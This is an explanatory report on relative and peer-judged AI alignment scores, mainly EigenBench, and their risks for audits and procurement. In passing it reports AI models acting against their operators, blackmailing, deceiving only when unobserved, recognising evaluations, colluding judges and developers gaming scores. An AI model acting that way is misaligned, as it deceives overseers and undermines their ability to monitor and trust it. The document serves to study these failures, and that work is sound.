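# Relative alignment rankings of AI models in audits and procurement: risks and safeguards

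## What a relative alignment score is and how an overseer might use it

In AI research, alignment means the match between how a model behaves and a stated set of values. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda written around a meeting of more than 100 participants, defines it as making or changing AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that current work is mostly about behaviour. Before anyone can check a model against a set of values, someone has to write them down, in a list often called a constitution.

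An alignment score is a number that represents how well an AI model is aligned. Some methods produce it by comparing models with one another, and a few of those have the models themselves do the comparing. Overseers (auditors, regulators, government buyers) need to know which kind of score they have before they rely on it.

### Fixed-standard scores, relative scores and value rankings

A driving test measures each candidate against a fixed standard, so anyone who reaches the pass mark passes, however well or badly others drive. College entrance exams often rank candidates against each other instead. A candidate at the 95th percentile did better than 95% of the others, but that doesn't show how much any of them know. *Criterion-Referenced Scoring Compares Performance to a Standard* (Houck, 2022) points out that percentile scoring has no true pass or fail, since half the candidates land in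 the bottom half whatever they can do. The distinction between these two kinds of scoring owes much to a 1963 article by Glaser, a University of Pittsburgh professor. According to ASCD's *Criterion Referenced Measurement Half a Century Wasted*, Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War with methods that mainly compared them with one another.

Some AI safety tests, like driving tests, score each candidate independently of the others. For example, *AM-Bench* (2026) puts ten leading models through 35 scenarios in which an AI agent could act against the people it works for, and measures how often it does. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 62.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near zero. Someone still has to choose a cut-off to turn these scores into passes or fails.

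A relative score shows only how a model compares with the others in a set. It is often an Elo rating, which comes from chess and uses a scale on which only differences have meaning. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, but both may still play badly. A score is peer-derived when the scored models themselves make the judgments, as in the method that *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) describes.

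Studies also use Elo ratings to measure which values a single model prioritizes. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) presents a model with dilemmas that set one value against another and ranks 16 values by how often each wins. Most models rank Privacy high and Creativity low. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) derives two measures from similar dilemmas: an Elo ranking of the 16 values within the model, and the percentage of relevant dilemmas in which the model picks an action tagged as risky, such as deception or power-seeking. These measures can point to different conclusions, since a model could rank Truthfulness first and still choose the risky action a third of the time.

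Ranking the values within a single model describes its character better than it predicts its conduct. Tim, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, ranked 3,302 values within each of several models. The rankings predicted held-out choices with 62.4% to 88.1% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. But rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favourite values mostly did not change whether it refused them.

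### Why a relative score cannot certify safety

Four invented models, A to D, violate a constitution in 1, 2, 4 and 8 of every 100 answers in spring. Suppose that a judge (an AI model that compares the answers of other models) favours whichever of two models violates the constitution less often, with odds equal to the ratio of their violation rates. B violates it twice as often as A, so the judge favours A two times out of three. By autumn, every model violates the constitution ten times as often as it did in spring.

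| Model | Violations per 100 answers, spring | Elo rating, spring | Violations per 100 answers, autumn | Elo rating, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1681 | 10 | 1681 |
| B | 2 | 1560 | 20 | 1560 |
| C | 4 | 1440 | 40 | 1440 |
| D | 8 | 1319 | 80 | 1319 |

The ratings stay the same because they are usually calculated with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and puts the chance that strength *a* beats strength *b* at *a* / (*a* + *b*). Dividing both strengths by ten does not change this fraction. An agency that tolerates up to five violations per hundred would have accepted A, B and C in spring and no model in autumn, but the ratings would not have shown the change.

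A uniform decline could instead add ten violations per hundred to each model's rate. The order would stay the same, but the ratings would move closer together. A careless reader might even think the weaker models were improving and catching up.

Measuring the ranking more carefully does not fix this. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied how well the rankings from 22 AI agent benchmarks would hold up under new test conditions. For complete systems (a model plus the software around it), reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994, where 1 is perfect. But their formula for ranking models excludes anything that shifts every model equally, because such a shift doesn't change the order. A ranking can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable and still give no information about whether the top model is acceptable.

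Scores against a fixed standard also have limits. *Controllable AI* (2026) argues that a benchmark measures typical behaviour on a fixed set of questions, which developers can overfit, whereas an engineering certificate comes with a proof and a statement of when it fails. So far, such proofs cover only single features or layers of a model. A good benchmark percentage is therefore not a certificate either, but it does change when all the models get worse, which a relative score may not.

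### Why people want relative scores anyway

Many questions of value have no agreed answer to score a model against. The preprint edition of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people often disagree about how AI systems should behave. Researchers can agree that an agent has failed a test if it blackmails someone. They will not agree on a percentage score for how kind an answer is, but they may well agree on which of two answers is kinder.

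Relative scores are also attractive because comparing seems easier than grading. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two AI judges assessed moments from the flights of a simulated landing craft, and both were more accurate when comparing the moments than when scoring them. The stronger judge gave so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs it scored within a batch were tied, compared with 2.7% when it ranked them directly. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that two judges agreed on which of two pieces of advice was better 88% of the time when they compared them directly, and 75% of the time when the order came from separate scores. For the overall quality of the advice, though, separate scores were more reliable.

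Other results weaken the case for comparison. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) attributes comparison's advantage to where judges place their marks on the scale, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected for that. *Who can we trust?* (2026) considers pairwise judgments more stable but notes that AI judges often prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The most worrying finding for an overseer is in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), where Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues gave weaker answers irrelevant features that judges like. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% for absolute scores. Comparison may be the better method when nobody is trying to win, but developers are trying to get their models ranked highly.

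Relative scores are also practical, because a buyer has to pick from the models on offer and a procurement office can rarely answer that none of them is good enough. The blog post *The missing column* complains that developers do not supply even a basis for comparison. In Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, the headline table compared the model with rivals from OpenAI and Google on coding and similar tasks, while the alignment chart compared it only with other Anthropic models. The post's author would accept a less capable model in exchange for a more trustworthy one, but has no figures on which to base that choice.

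### Five uses and what a mistake costs in each

There seems to be no public record yet of an overseer using a relative alignment score, so the risks described below are partly inferences from related evidence.

Suppose an agency buying an AI model can test only five of twenty candidates and uses a ranking to choose them. Its tests may catch a bad model that makes the shortlist, but a good model left off goes untested, so the mistake is never discovered. The order also depends on what the buyer cares about. *aiXamine* (2026) weighted the same safety results for six kinds of buyer, including hospitals and customer-service desks, and four different models came first. Among the top 15, 27% of the pairwise orderings reversed from one kind of buyer to another. An essay from The AI Research Center, *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, advises institutions to use a rank to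 start a review, but not to decide its outcome. It cites as a warning a public leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face. When Hugging Face fixed an error in how the leaderboard marked mathematics answers in February 2025, some models moved more than 200 places, although the models themselves had not changed.

**A minimum rank for eligibility** is a rating-dependent rule, meaning a law, contract or policy that attaches a consequence to a given rating or rank. A rule that accepts only the top seven models would admit all seven even if they were all dangerous, and would exclude the eighth even if it were sound. A developer could also push a rival below the cut-off by entering several versions of its own model. The cut-off also tends to fall in the middle of the ranking, where ranks are least stable. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under a range of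 tests and scoring methods. The models at the extremes barely moved, while the seven in the middle had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places, and one finance model's rank varied across nine places. For a firm near the cut-off, eligibility could depend on the choice of scoring method.

An overseer might use relative alignment scores to decide which models get a deeper audit. Auditing a harmless model wastes time, but skipping a dangerous one because it ranked well is much worse, since the audit would have exposed the mistake. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), Grok 4.20 was the least safe of twelve models on two tests and the safest on another, AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest on AgentHarm but got the worst possible score on AgentDojo. An auditor who started with the lowest-ranked models on AgentDojo would reach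 Grok 4.20 last.

**Evidence in an audit report.** An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system meets stated requirements, and a rank does not directly show whether it does. Readers may take "second of fifteen" to mean that the model passed, and this mistake can harm people who never saw how the score was produced. The score may also cover only the model, while an agency buys the model together with the setup it runs in. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) tested three leading models in four setups and found that one setup, built to help users check the model's answers, raised one model to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another.

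An overseer might use alignment scores to choose which model will monitor or grade other models. A poor choice affects every model under supervision and is hard to notice, because a poor monitor doesn't raise alarms. The Singapore agenda lists verifying that supervising AI is trustworthy among its research priorities, as developers are already automating oversight internally. A high alignment score is weak evidence that a model can be trusted as a monitor, because behaving well and noticing bad behaviour are separate skills. A monitor might also favour models from its own company. *Value Leakage* (2026) warns that even a subtle bias of this kind would undermine a model's use as a monitor, though the biases it measured were often small and it did not test high-stakes tasks.

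### How scores go wrong once something depends on them

Several terms describe what happens to ratings when money or permission depends on them. Some come from credit ratings, which are also relative opinions.

- *Issuer-pays* is an arrangement in which the party being rated pays the rater. A harsh rater then risks losing a customer.
- *Rating shopping* means obtaining several ratings and using only the most favourable. Every rating can be honest and the published one will still flatter.
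- *Gaming* means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure.
- *Herding* means that raters move toward one another's verdicts. Five matching opinions may then hold little more evidence than one.

Gaming is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways this happens to AI benchmarks: training on data that includes the test items, reporting results selectively, and tuning a model to its raters' tastes. The third is the clearest risk when the raters are other models. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends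 on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

Gaming may be a worse problem for alignment scores than for coding scores. *The missing column* raises this objection to its own proposal to put an alignment number on every product launch. The best way to look good at coding may be to be good at it, and if a coding score is gamed, the buyer gets a model that codes worse than advertised. If an alignment score is gamed, the buyer gets a model that looks safe but isn't, which is the failure the score was supposed to detect. The buyer will probably also take longer to find out, because bad code tends to break in ordinary use, while a model that deceives people may do so rarely, or only when it believes it is unobserved.

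The post's author concedes the asymmetry but replies that the present arrangement is no better, since the public has to take each company's word for its private tests, and an imperfect public score would at least draw outside scrutiny. That is a fair argument for publishing scores, but a much weaker one for tying contracts or permissions to them, because doing so gives developers a reason to game the scores. Outside scrutiny also works only on behaviour that outsiders can see, and the Singapore agenda reports that some models have begun to recognise when they are being evaluated.

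## EigenBench: scores from models judging one another

EigenBench scores AI models by having them judge one another's answers against a constitution. Chang and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The method takes a set of models, a constitution and a set of prompts, called scenarios, and gives each model one score without being given correct answers.

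EigenBench is a research tool so far, but Chang and colleagues propose, among other uses, a leaderboard for whatever constitution an organisation cares about. They also plan a website, ValueArena, to display these leaderboards.

### From two answers to a verdict

In each comparison, two models answer the same scenario, usually a question from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. A third model, the judge, reads the constitution, the scenario and one answer at a time, and writes a reflection on how well each answer fits the constitution. It then uses its reflections to compare the two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The constitution for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, and the judge gives a verdict on each.

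In an example from Chang and colleagues, two models answered a question about how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 answered with a joke that people would trip over their own shoelaces first, and Grok 4 said extinction wasn't inevitable. Claude 4 Sonnet judged Grok 4's answer more compassionate.

The judge doesn't see the models' names. The answering models don't see the constitution and aren't told that their answers will be judged, which should help with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. They may still recognise this one, because the prompt tells them to answer in character and never mention being an AI, which few real users write. The random draw can also make a model judge its own answer. *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), in which eight models set one another questions and grade the results, rules this out.

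Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. Chang and colleagues tested five small models and found that Claude 3 Haiku chose the second answer in 40% of pairs regardless of which answer it was, while GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first in 42%. Having the judges write reflections beforehand cut these figures to 26% and 24%. To handle the remaining bias, EigenBench shows the judge every pair in both orders and records a tie if its two choices conflict. About a fifth of the pairs in this test still ended in such ties, so some of EigenBench's ties show only that the judge chose inconsistently.

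### From verdicts to scores

EigenBench then converts the verdicts into strengths, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. If two models have strengths *a* and *b* for a given judge, the probabilities that the judge prefers the first, declares a tie or prefers the second are in the ratio *a* : λ√(*ab*) : *b*, where a higher λ (lambda) means that judge declares ties more often. With strengths of 4 and 1 and a λ of 1, the ratio is 4 : 2 : 1, so the judge prefers the stronger model 57% of the time and declares a tie 29% of the time.

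Two judges may read the same constitution differently, so EigenBench lets them assign different strengths to the same model. It gives every model a list of numbers, its disposition, that describes the model on several hidden aspects of the constitution. Every judge gets a matching list, its lens, for how much weight it puts on each aspect. To calculate the strength a judge assigns to a model, EigenBench multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and takes the exponential. It searches for the lists that make the observed verdicts most likely. Chang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the personas of 20 historical figures and had them all apply the same kindness constitution. The lenses still differed, lining up from secular figures such as Richard Feynman and Lenin to Pope Francis.

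EigenBench then uses the strengths to compute a trust matrix, *T*, with a row for each judge and a column for each model. Each entry is the chance that the judge would pick that model's answer as the best of all, with a coin toss if two tied for best. The entry for a model of strength *a* is proportional to *a* + ½ Σ λ√(*ab*), where the sum runs over the strengths *b* of all the other models. Each row adds up to 1, so a judge must distribute exactly one unit of trust even when all the answers are bad.

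Here is a trust matrix for three invented models, P, Q and R:

| Judge | Trust in P | Trust in Q | Trust in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A plain average of the judges gives P 0.4, Q 0.333 and R 0.267. EigenBench instead gives more weight to judges that score well themselves, using EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for managing reputations in peer-to-peer networks. A model's score is the sum of the trust it receives from each judge, weighted by that judge's own score. For the whole list of scores *t*, this is *t* = *tT*.

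The equation can be solved by repetition, even though it looks circular. Starting with equal weights gives the plain averages. Using those averages as the new weights gives 0.413, 0.333 and 0.253, and after a few more rounds the scores settle at about 0.417, 0.333 and 0.25. Chang and colleagues compare this to a rotating judgeship in which each judge appoints the model whose answer it rates best as the next judge. A model's score is the share of time it would spend as judge.

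Finally, the formula Elo = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(*Nt*), where *N* is the number of models, converts the scores to Elo ratings. A model with an equal share of the trust gets 1500. P, Q and R get 1539, 1500 and 1450, while the plain average would give them 1532, 1500 and 1461. The weighting widens the gap between P and R but does not change the order of the three models.

EigenTrust can change which model ranks first. Suppose that P and Q each give 0.5 of their trust to P, 0.4 to Q and 0.1 to R, while R gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The plain average puts Q ahead of P, by 0.467 to 0.4. EigenTrust puts P ahead of Q, by 0.467 to 0.422, because R's scores now count for a ninth of the total instead of a third. R lost influence because P and Q gave its answers low scores, although nobody has tested whether R is a poor judge.

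### Do better-aligned models judge better?

Taking influence away from R makes sense only if models that behave well also judge well. Chang and colleagues call this a key premise of the method but doubt that it holds for every trait. They write that kind models are probably better at judging kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better at judging plain speech.

The premise has some support from *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025). The study ranked 15 models by the quality of their answers, and again by how well their verdicts matched those of a reference judge, GPT-4o. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 on one set of instructions and 0.97 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures exclude more than half of the items, because GPT-4o's verdicts on them were inconsistent when the order of the answers was swapped. With those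 items included, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79. Both rankings also relied on GPT-4o's verdicts, so a model with similar preferences would do well in both. And Liu and colleagues use "alignment" to mean general helpfulness, which is quite different from kindness or conservatism.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that models that were better at answering questions with right answers also tended to be better at judging answers to them, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in general knowledge and 0.90 in code.

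The correlations between answering well and judging well in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) are weak evidence about values, because a model that knows the answer can both give it and recognise it. The link is also disputed. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that the correlation was weak under ordinary judging prompts and rose by 0.35 on average when the judge used its own answer as a reference.

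*The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) challenges EigenBench most directly. It had twelve models write analogies and grade one another's, and scored writing and judging separately. Two Claude Opus models wrote nearly as well as the winner but scored only about half as high as the two best judges at spotting factual errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, came fifth at writing. Nordfors concludes that this contradicts EigenBench's premise, at least for facts. However, the published scores partly support the premise. The models' rankings for writing and factual judging have a correlation of about 0.85, and the best writer was also the second-best judge. The premise seems to hold between good and poor models but fail among the top few, which buyers are most likely to be choosing between.

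Nordfors also objects in principle that agreement among judges is a sign of competence only if there is a truth for them to agree on, and that on matters of taste, rewarding agreement would "launder conformity into competence". EigenBench is open to much the same objection because it rewards judges whose answers the other judges like.

Two studies provide weaker evidence against EigenBench than they first appear to. In *VALCON*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to write examples that obeyed or broke a stated value, and later to say which were which. GPT-5.1 agreed with its own labels more than 99% of the time, but one Qwen model agreed only 71% of the time. An audit of 200 disagreements attributed 82% of them to the writing and 15% to the judging. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports that the strongest of seven judges came last at noticing omissions, while the weakest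 tied for first. If that held up, giving each judge a single weight for all purposes would be too crude, but the test had only 50 items of this kind and the differences may be due to chance.

None of these experiments tests the premise on values. Such a test would require human judgments of kindness and a check of whether the kinder models agree with those judgments more often.

### Other ways to weight the judges

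Other peer-ranking methods don't need the premise. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, weight each judge by how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A judge whose verdicts are nearly random gets little weight, however good its own answers are. In a panel of eight judges, the weights ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. On data from a public chatbot leaderboard, the weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. Xu and colleagues also show that with equal weights, more data can make a ranking "more confidently wrong", because the error margins shrink around a biased result.

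But a sharp judge can still be wrong. If most of a panel shares a bias, the judge that applies it most consistently will get the most weight. Xu and colleagues leave shared errors to future work.

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give every judge an equal vote. Six models each rank all the answers to a question, and a voting rule called Kemeny–Young finds the order that contradicts the fewest of their pairwise preferences. On a set of general questions, this order had an average correlation of 0.37 with human rankings, compared with 0.31 for the best single judge. The match was closest on tasks such as mathematics and weaker on creative writing, which is discouraging for alignment scores because they have more in common with creative writing.

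### What the validation tests found

In the main experiment, Chang and colleagues scored eight models on three constitutions, using about 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 scenarios for each.

| Model | Universal kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 |
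| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 |

An agency that accepted only models scoring at least 1500 would admit three models under the kindness constitution and six under the conservatism constitution. Kimi K2 ranks last on conservatism and first on deep ecology. Rankings should vary this way because the method measures fit with a particular constitution. A rule requiring a high "alignment score" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the constitution.

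The models' ratings of themselves differ from their EigenBench rankings. Grok 4 rated its own kindness at 7 out of 7 and came sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating of the eight models and came third.

Chang and colleagues also combined five models with five persona settings (none, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and scored the 25 combinations for kindness. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. They reasonably take the 21% as a sign that models have dispositions that persist when the prompt changes. The 79% matters more to a buyer, because agencies usually add their own instructions to a model, and a cut-off applied to the model without them would miss most of what determines the score. The 79% also includes cases where a persona affects one model more than another, so buyers can't apply a standard correction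 for each prompt.

In a test of character training, Llama 3.1 8b scored 1426 on a constitution about being loving, the lowest of six small models. Fine-tuning it on that constitution raised its score to 1573, and putting the constitution in its prompt instead raised it to 1579. The score evidently responds to the trait it is supposed to measure, although two of the six judges were these loving versions and may have favoured each other. But a vendor who knew the constitution could also raise a model from well below a cut-off of 1500 to well above it by adding a page of text to the prompt, then leave that text out of the product.

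To compare the models' judgments with people's, Chang and colleagues recruited seven human raters, some of them from their own team. Each rater judged answers to about 50 scenarios for kindness, and the researchers worked out how each would divide one unit of trust among the eight models. For each pair of raters, they then added up the differences in trust across the models. The total averaged 0.3133 between two humans and 0.3130 between a human and a model, so both kinds of pair placed about a sixth of their trust differently. Chang and colleagues conclude that models approximate human judgments about as closely as humans approximate one another's.

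The human average includes each rater's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros it is about 0.37, which makes the models look even better. But each human's result is noisy because it rests on only about 400 verdicts, and this noise enters comparisons between two humans twice but those between a human and a model only once. The test is encouraging about individual AI judges, at least on kindness. It doesn't show that weighting the judges by their own scores helps, and seven raters are too few to represent the public. An agency that uses a cut-off could probably change which models it accepts by changing the rater, human or AI.

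The last test used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged one another's choices without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking had a Kendall tau of 0.77 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for a random ranking. A random ranking would match this closely about once in 200,000 tries.

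That is a strong result for a ranking as a whole, but a buyer needs each model's place to be right. Kimi K2 ranked third by accuracy, with 75.8% of its answers correct, but EigenBench put it eighth. A shortlist of EigenBench's top five would have left it out and included Gemini 2.0 Flash, which got 62.1%. The scores also compressed large differences. Grok 3 Mini, with 84% correct, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, with 51.5%, would be only about 22 Elo points apart. Science questions also suit EigenBench's premise unusually well.

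### What moved the scores

The choice of scenarios made a large difference when Chang and colleagues scored five models for kindness on the Reddit questions, on moral dilemmas from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, and on messages that volunteers had written to a chatbot.

| Model | Chatbot messages | Reddit questions | Moral dilemmas | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
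| Grok 4 | 1559 | 1468 | 1493 | 91 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1460 | 1530 | 1538 | 78 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1403 | 1478 | 1433 | 75 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1448 | 1419 | 1468 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1568 | 1567 | 1543 | 25 |

EigenBench describes the scores as relatively consistent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three sets of scenarios. But the scores aren't consistent enough for a cut-off of 1500. An agency using that cut-off would accept Claude 4 Sonnet and reject Grok 4 with the Reddit questions, and do the opposite with the chatbot messages. The agency would need scenarios that resemble its own work, and none of the three sets is much like the work of a benefits office.

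The wording of the constitution mattered less. Five models each wrote a version of the conservatism constitution from Russell Kirk's ten conservative principles. Across the five versions, no model's score had a standard deviation above 16 points, which is small next to Grok 4's 91-point jump. Models also didn't seem to score higher under the constitutions they had written. Still, six of the eight models in the main conservatism run scored just above 1500, within 24 points of one another, so a rewording could plausibly push one of them below the cut-off.

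A model's score also depends on which other models are in the set. Grok 4 scored 1501 for kindness in a group of four, 1486 after Claude 4 Sonnet joined, and 1478 after Claude 3.5 Haiku joined too. If the pass mark were 1500, Grok 4 would have passed in the first group and failed in the other two, even though the model itself had not changed. A developer might try to exploit this by entering models that favour one another, and Chang and colleagues found that such models' scores rise quickly as their number grows.

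These figures understate the problem, because Chang and colleagues held the average of the original four models fixed to make the scores comparable. The ordinary formula multiplies each model's share of trust by the number of models, *N*, so adding a model that receives almost no trust raises the ratings of the others. If such a model joined P, Q and R, their shares would barely change, but each would gain about 50 points. R would rise from 1450 to 1500 and pass. A cut-off in Elo points therefore means little unless the rule also fixes the set of models.

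Collecting more comparisons reduces only one source of error, the random variation in the scores. In a run with 37 models, Chang and colleagues found that halving this variation takes roughly four times as many comparisons, each of which needs five calls to a model. The published 95% confidence intervals cover this variation but not the choice of scenarios, so an agency could be wrong to treat a model's pass as secure even if its whole interval is above 1500.

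### Rare failures and human judges

Chang and colleagues say that the score summarises average behaviour. They distinguish this from research on worst cases, such as rare catastrophic failures, attacks that get past a model's safeguards, and models that scheme against their own training. They consider both important but think that average behaviour gets too little attention, especially since many AI agents may interact with one another in future.

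EigenBench would be a poor way to look for rare failures. A verdict records which answer is better but not by how much, so a dangerous answer lowers a model's score no more than a slightly cold one. A failure that happens once in 1,000 scenarios also has a 37% chance of not appearing in a run of 1,000. An agency would still need a separate test for severe failures, however high it set its cut-off.

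Chang and colleagues propose bringing in outside judgment by reserving a fixed share of the weight for human judges. If humans get a share *w* and divide their trust as *h*, the scores become *t* = (1 − *w*)*tT* + *wh*. The models' judgments can't reduce the human share, because it is set independently of them. In a trial with six models and two humans, the scores from the models alone generally fell between those of the two humans.

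The weight given to human judges, *w*, can decide which model ranks first. Suppose a human judge of P, Q and R disagrees with the models and gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With a tenth of the weight, the human narrows the gaps, but P still leads with 0.390 to R's 0.280. With half the weight, R leads with 0.389 to P's 0.295, and its Elo rating rises from 1450 to 1527. An agency using this option would have to choose the human judges and set their weight before seeing the scores. Otherwise, it could pick the winner by adjusting *w*.

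## Related, correlated and colluding judges: what experiments found

EigenBench treats agreement among AI judges as evidence about the models they judge. Agreement is weaker evidence if some judges are related to the model they are judging, if their judgments all draw on the same source, or if the model has asked them to favour it. Experiments have found that AI judges can agree for reasons like these.

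### Judges that favour their own family

A model family is a line of related models from one developer, such as Llama or Qwen. Family preference is extra support that a judge gives to models from its own family. It is hard to measure because a judge may repeatedly choose its own family's answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises this problem for judges that assess their own answers. When a strong model prefers its own answer to a weak model's, its win rate doesn't show whether the preference comes from bias or from the answer's quality.

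Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and a set of answers, but no judge assessed answers it had written. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared every pair of families in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgments. A judge's support for a family is the share of that family's comparisons that the judge decided in its favour, with each tie counting as half a win.

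Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes bias with the strength of the family's answers. Across the four families, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer strength. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62% support and the other families 46% on average, a gap of 16 points, while the Yi judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%. These figures make the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest, so even an unbiased Qwen judge would have favoured Qwen.

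Awuni and colleagues instead gave the same answers to four judges, one from each model family. They checked whether each family's answers got more support from its own judge than from the other three, a comparison in which differences in answer quality cancel out.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
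| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The Llama row is off by 0.1 because of rounding.) The Yi judge was as biased as the Qwen judge, but Yi's weak answers had hidden its bias.

The family preference did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues added the verdicts of two human graders who didn't know which model had written which answer. This suggests that the judges weren't just detecting real merits in their relatives' answers that other judges missed, but the check is only partial because the graders agreed on just 266 of 400 pairs.

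Familiarity may explain more of the preference. The judges could predict their own family's text more easily, giving its words and word fragments about twice the probability they gave those in other families' text. Adjusting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference. If it does, hiding the models' names, as EigenBench does, won't help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding names removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own answers.

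The average lift was 6.7 points, larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of the public leaderboard AlpacaEval 2.0, though the two figures measure different things. Awuni and colleagues also compared a balanced panel, with one judge from each family, to a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two competitors. Switching panels changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. Some of this may not be favouritism, since removing one family from a balanced panel also changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. Still, an agency choosing between two closely matched models can expect the choice of judges to decide some comparisons.

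Results from other studies are more mixed. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges assessed customer-service conversations. Each gave its own family the largest advantage, though the effect was weakest for GPT-5. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges favoured related models, but that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five judges chose between answers from Gemini and Claude, and a judge's family did not consistently predict its choices.

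*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) reports surprising counter-evidence. It tested six judges, of which three were diffusion models, which fill in many words at once, and three were ordinary models, which write one word after another. Two judges marked down other models that generated text the same way they did, DiffusionGemma by 0.46 points on a ten-point scale and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.21. This is weak evidence about family preference, because models from rival companies can generate text the same way. Five of the six judges also favoured their own answers. Family preference seems to be common but uneven, so an overseer would need to measure it for each judge rather than apply a standard correction.

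### Nine judges can carry about two votes

Unrelated judges can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine leading models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as correct.

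A majority vote works well when judges err independently, because the majority outvotes the few who are wrong. Each of Kohli's judges was right about two times in three. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

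The effective number of judges is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

n_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0), and as one if they always err on the same items (φ = 1). Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, since a hundred would count as 2.5 and the formula can never exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

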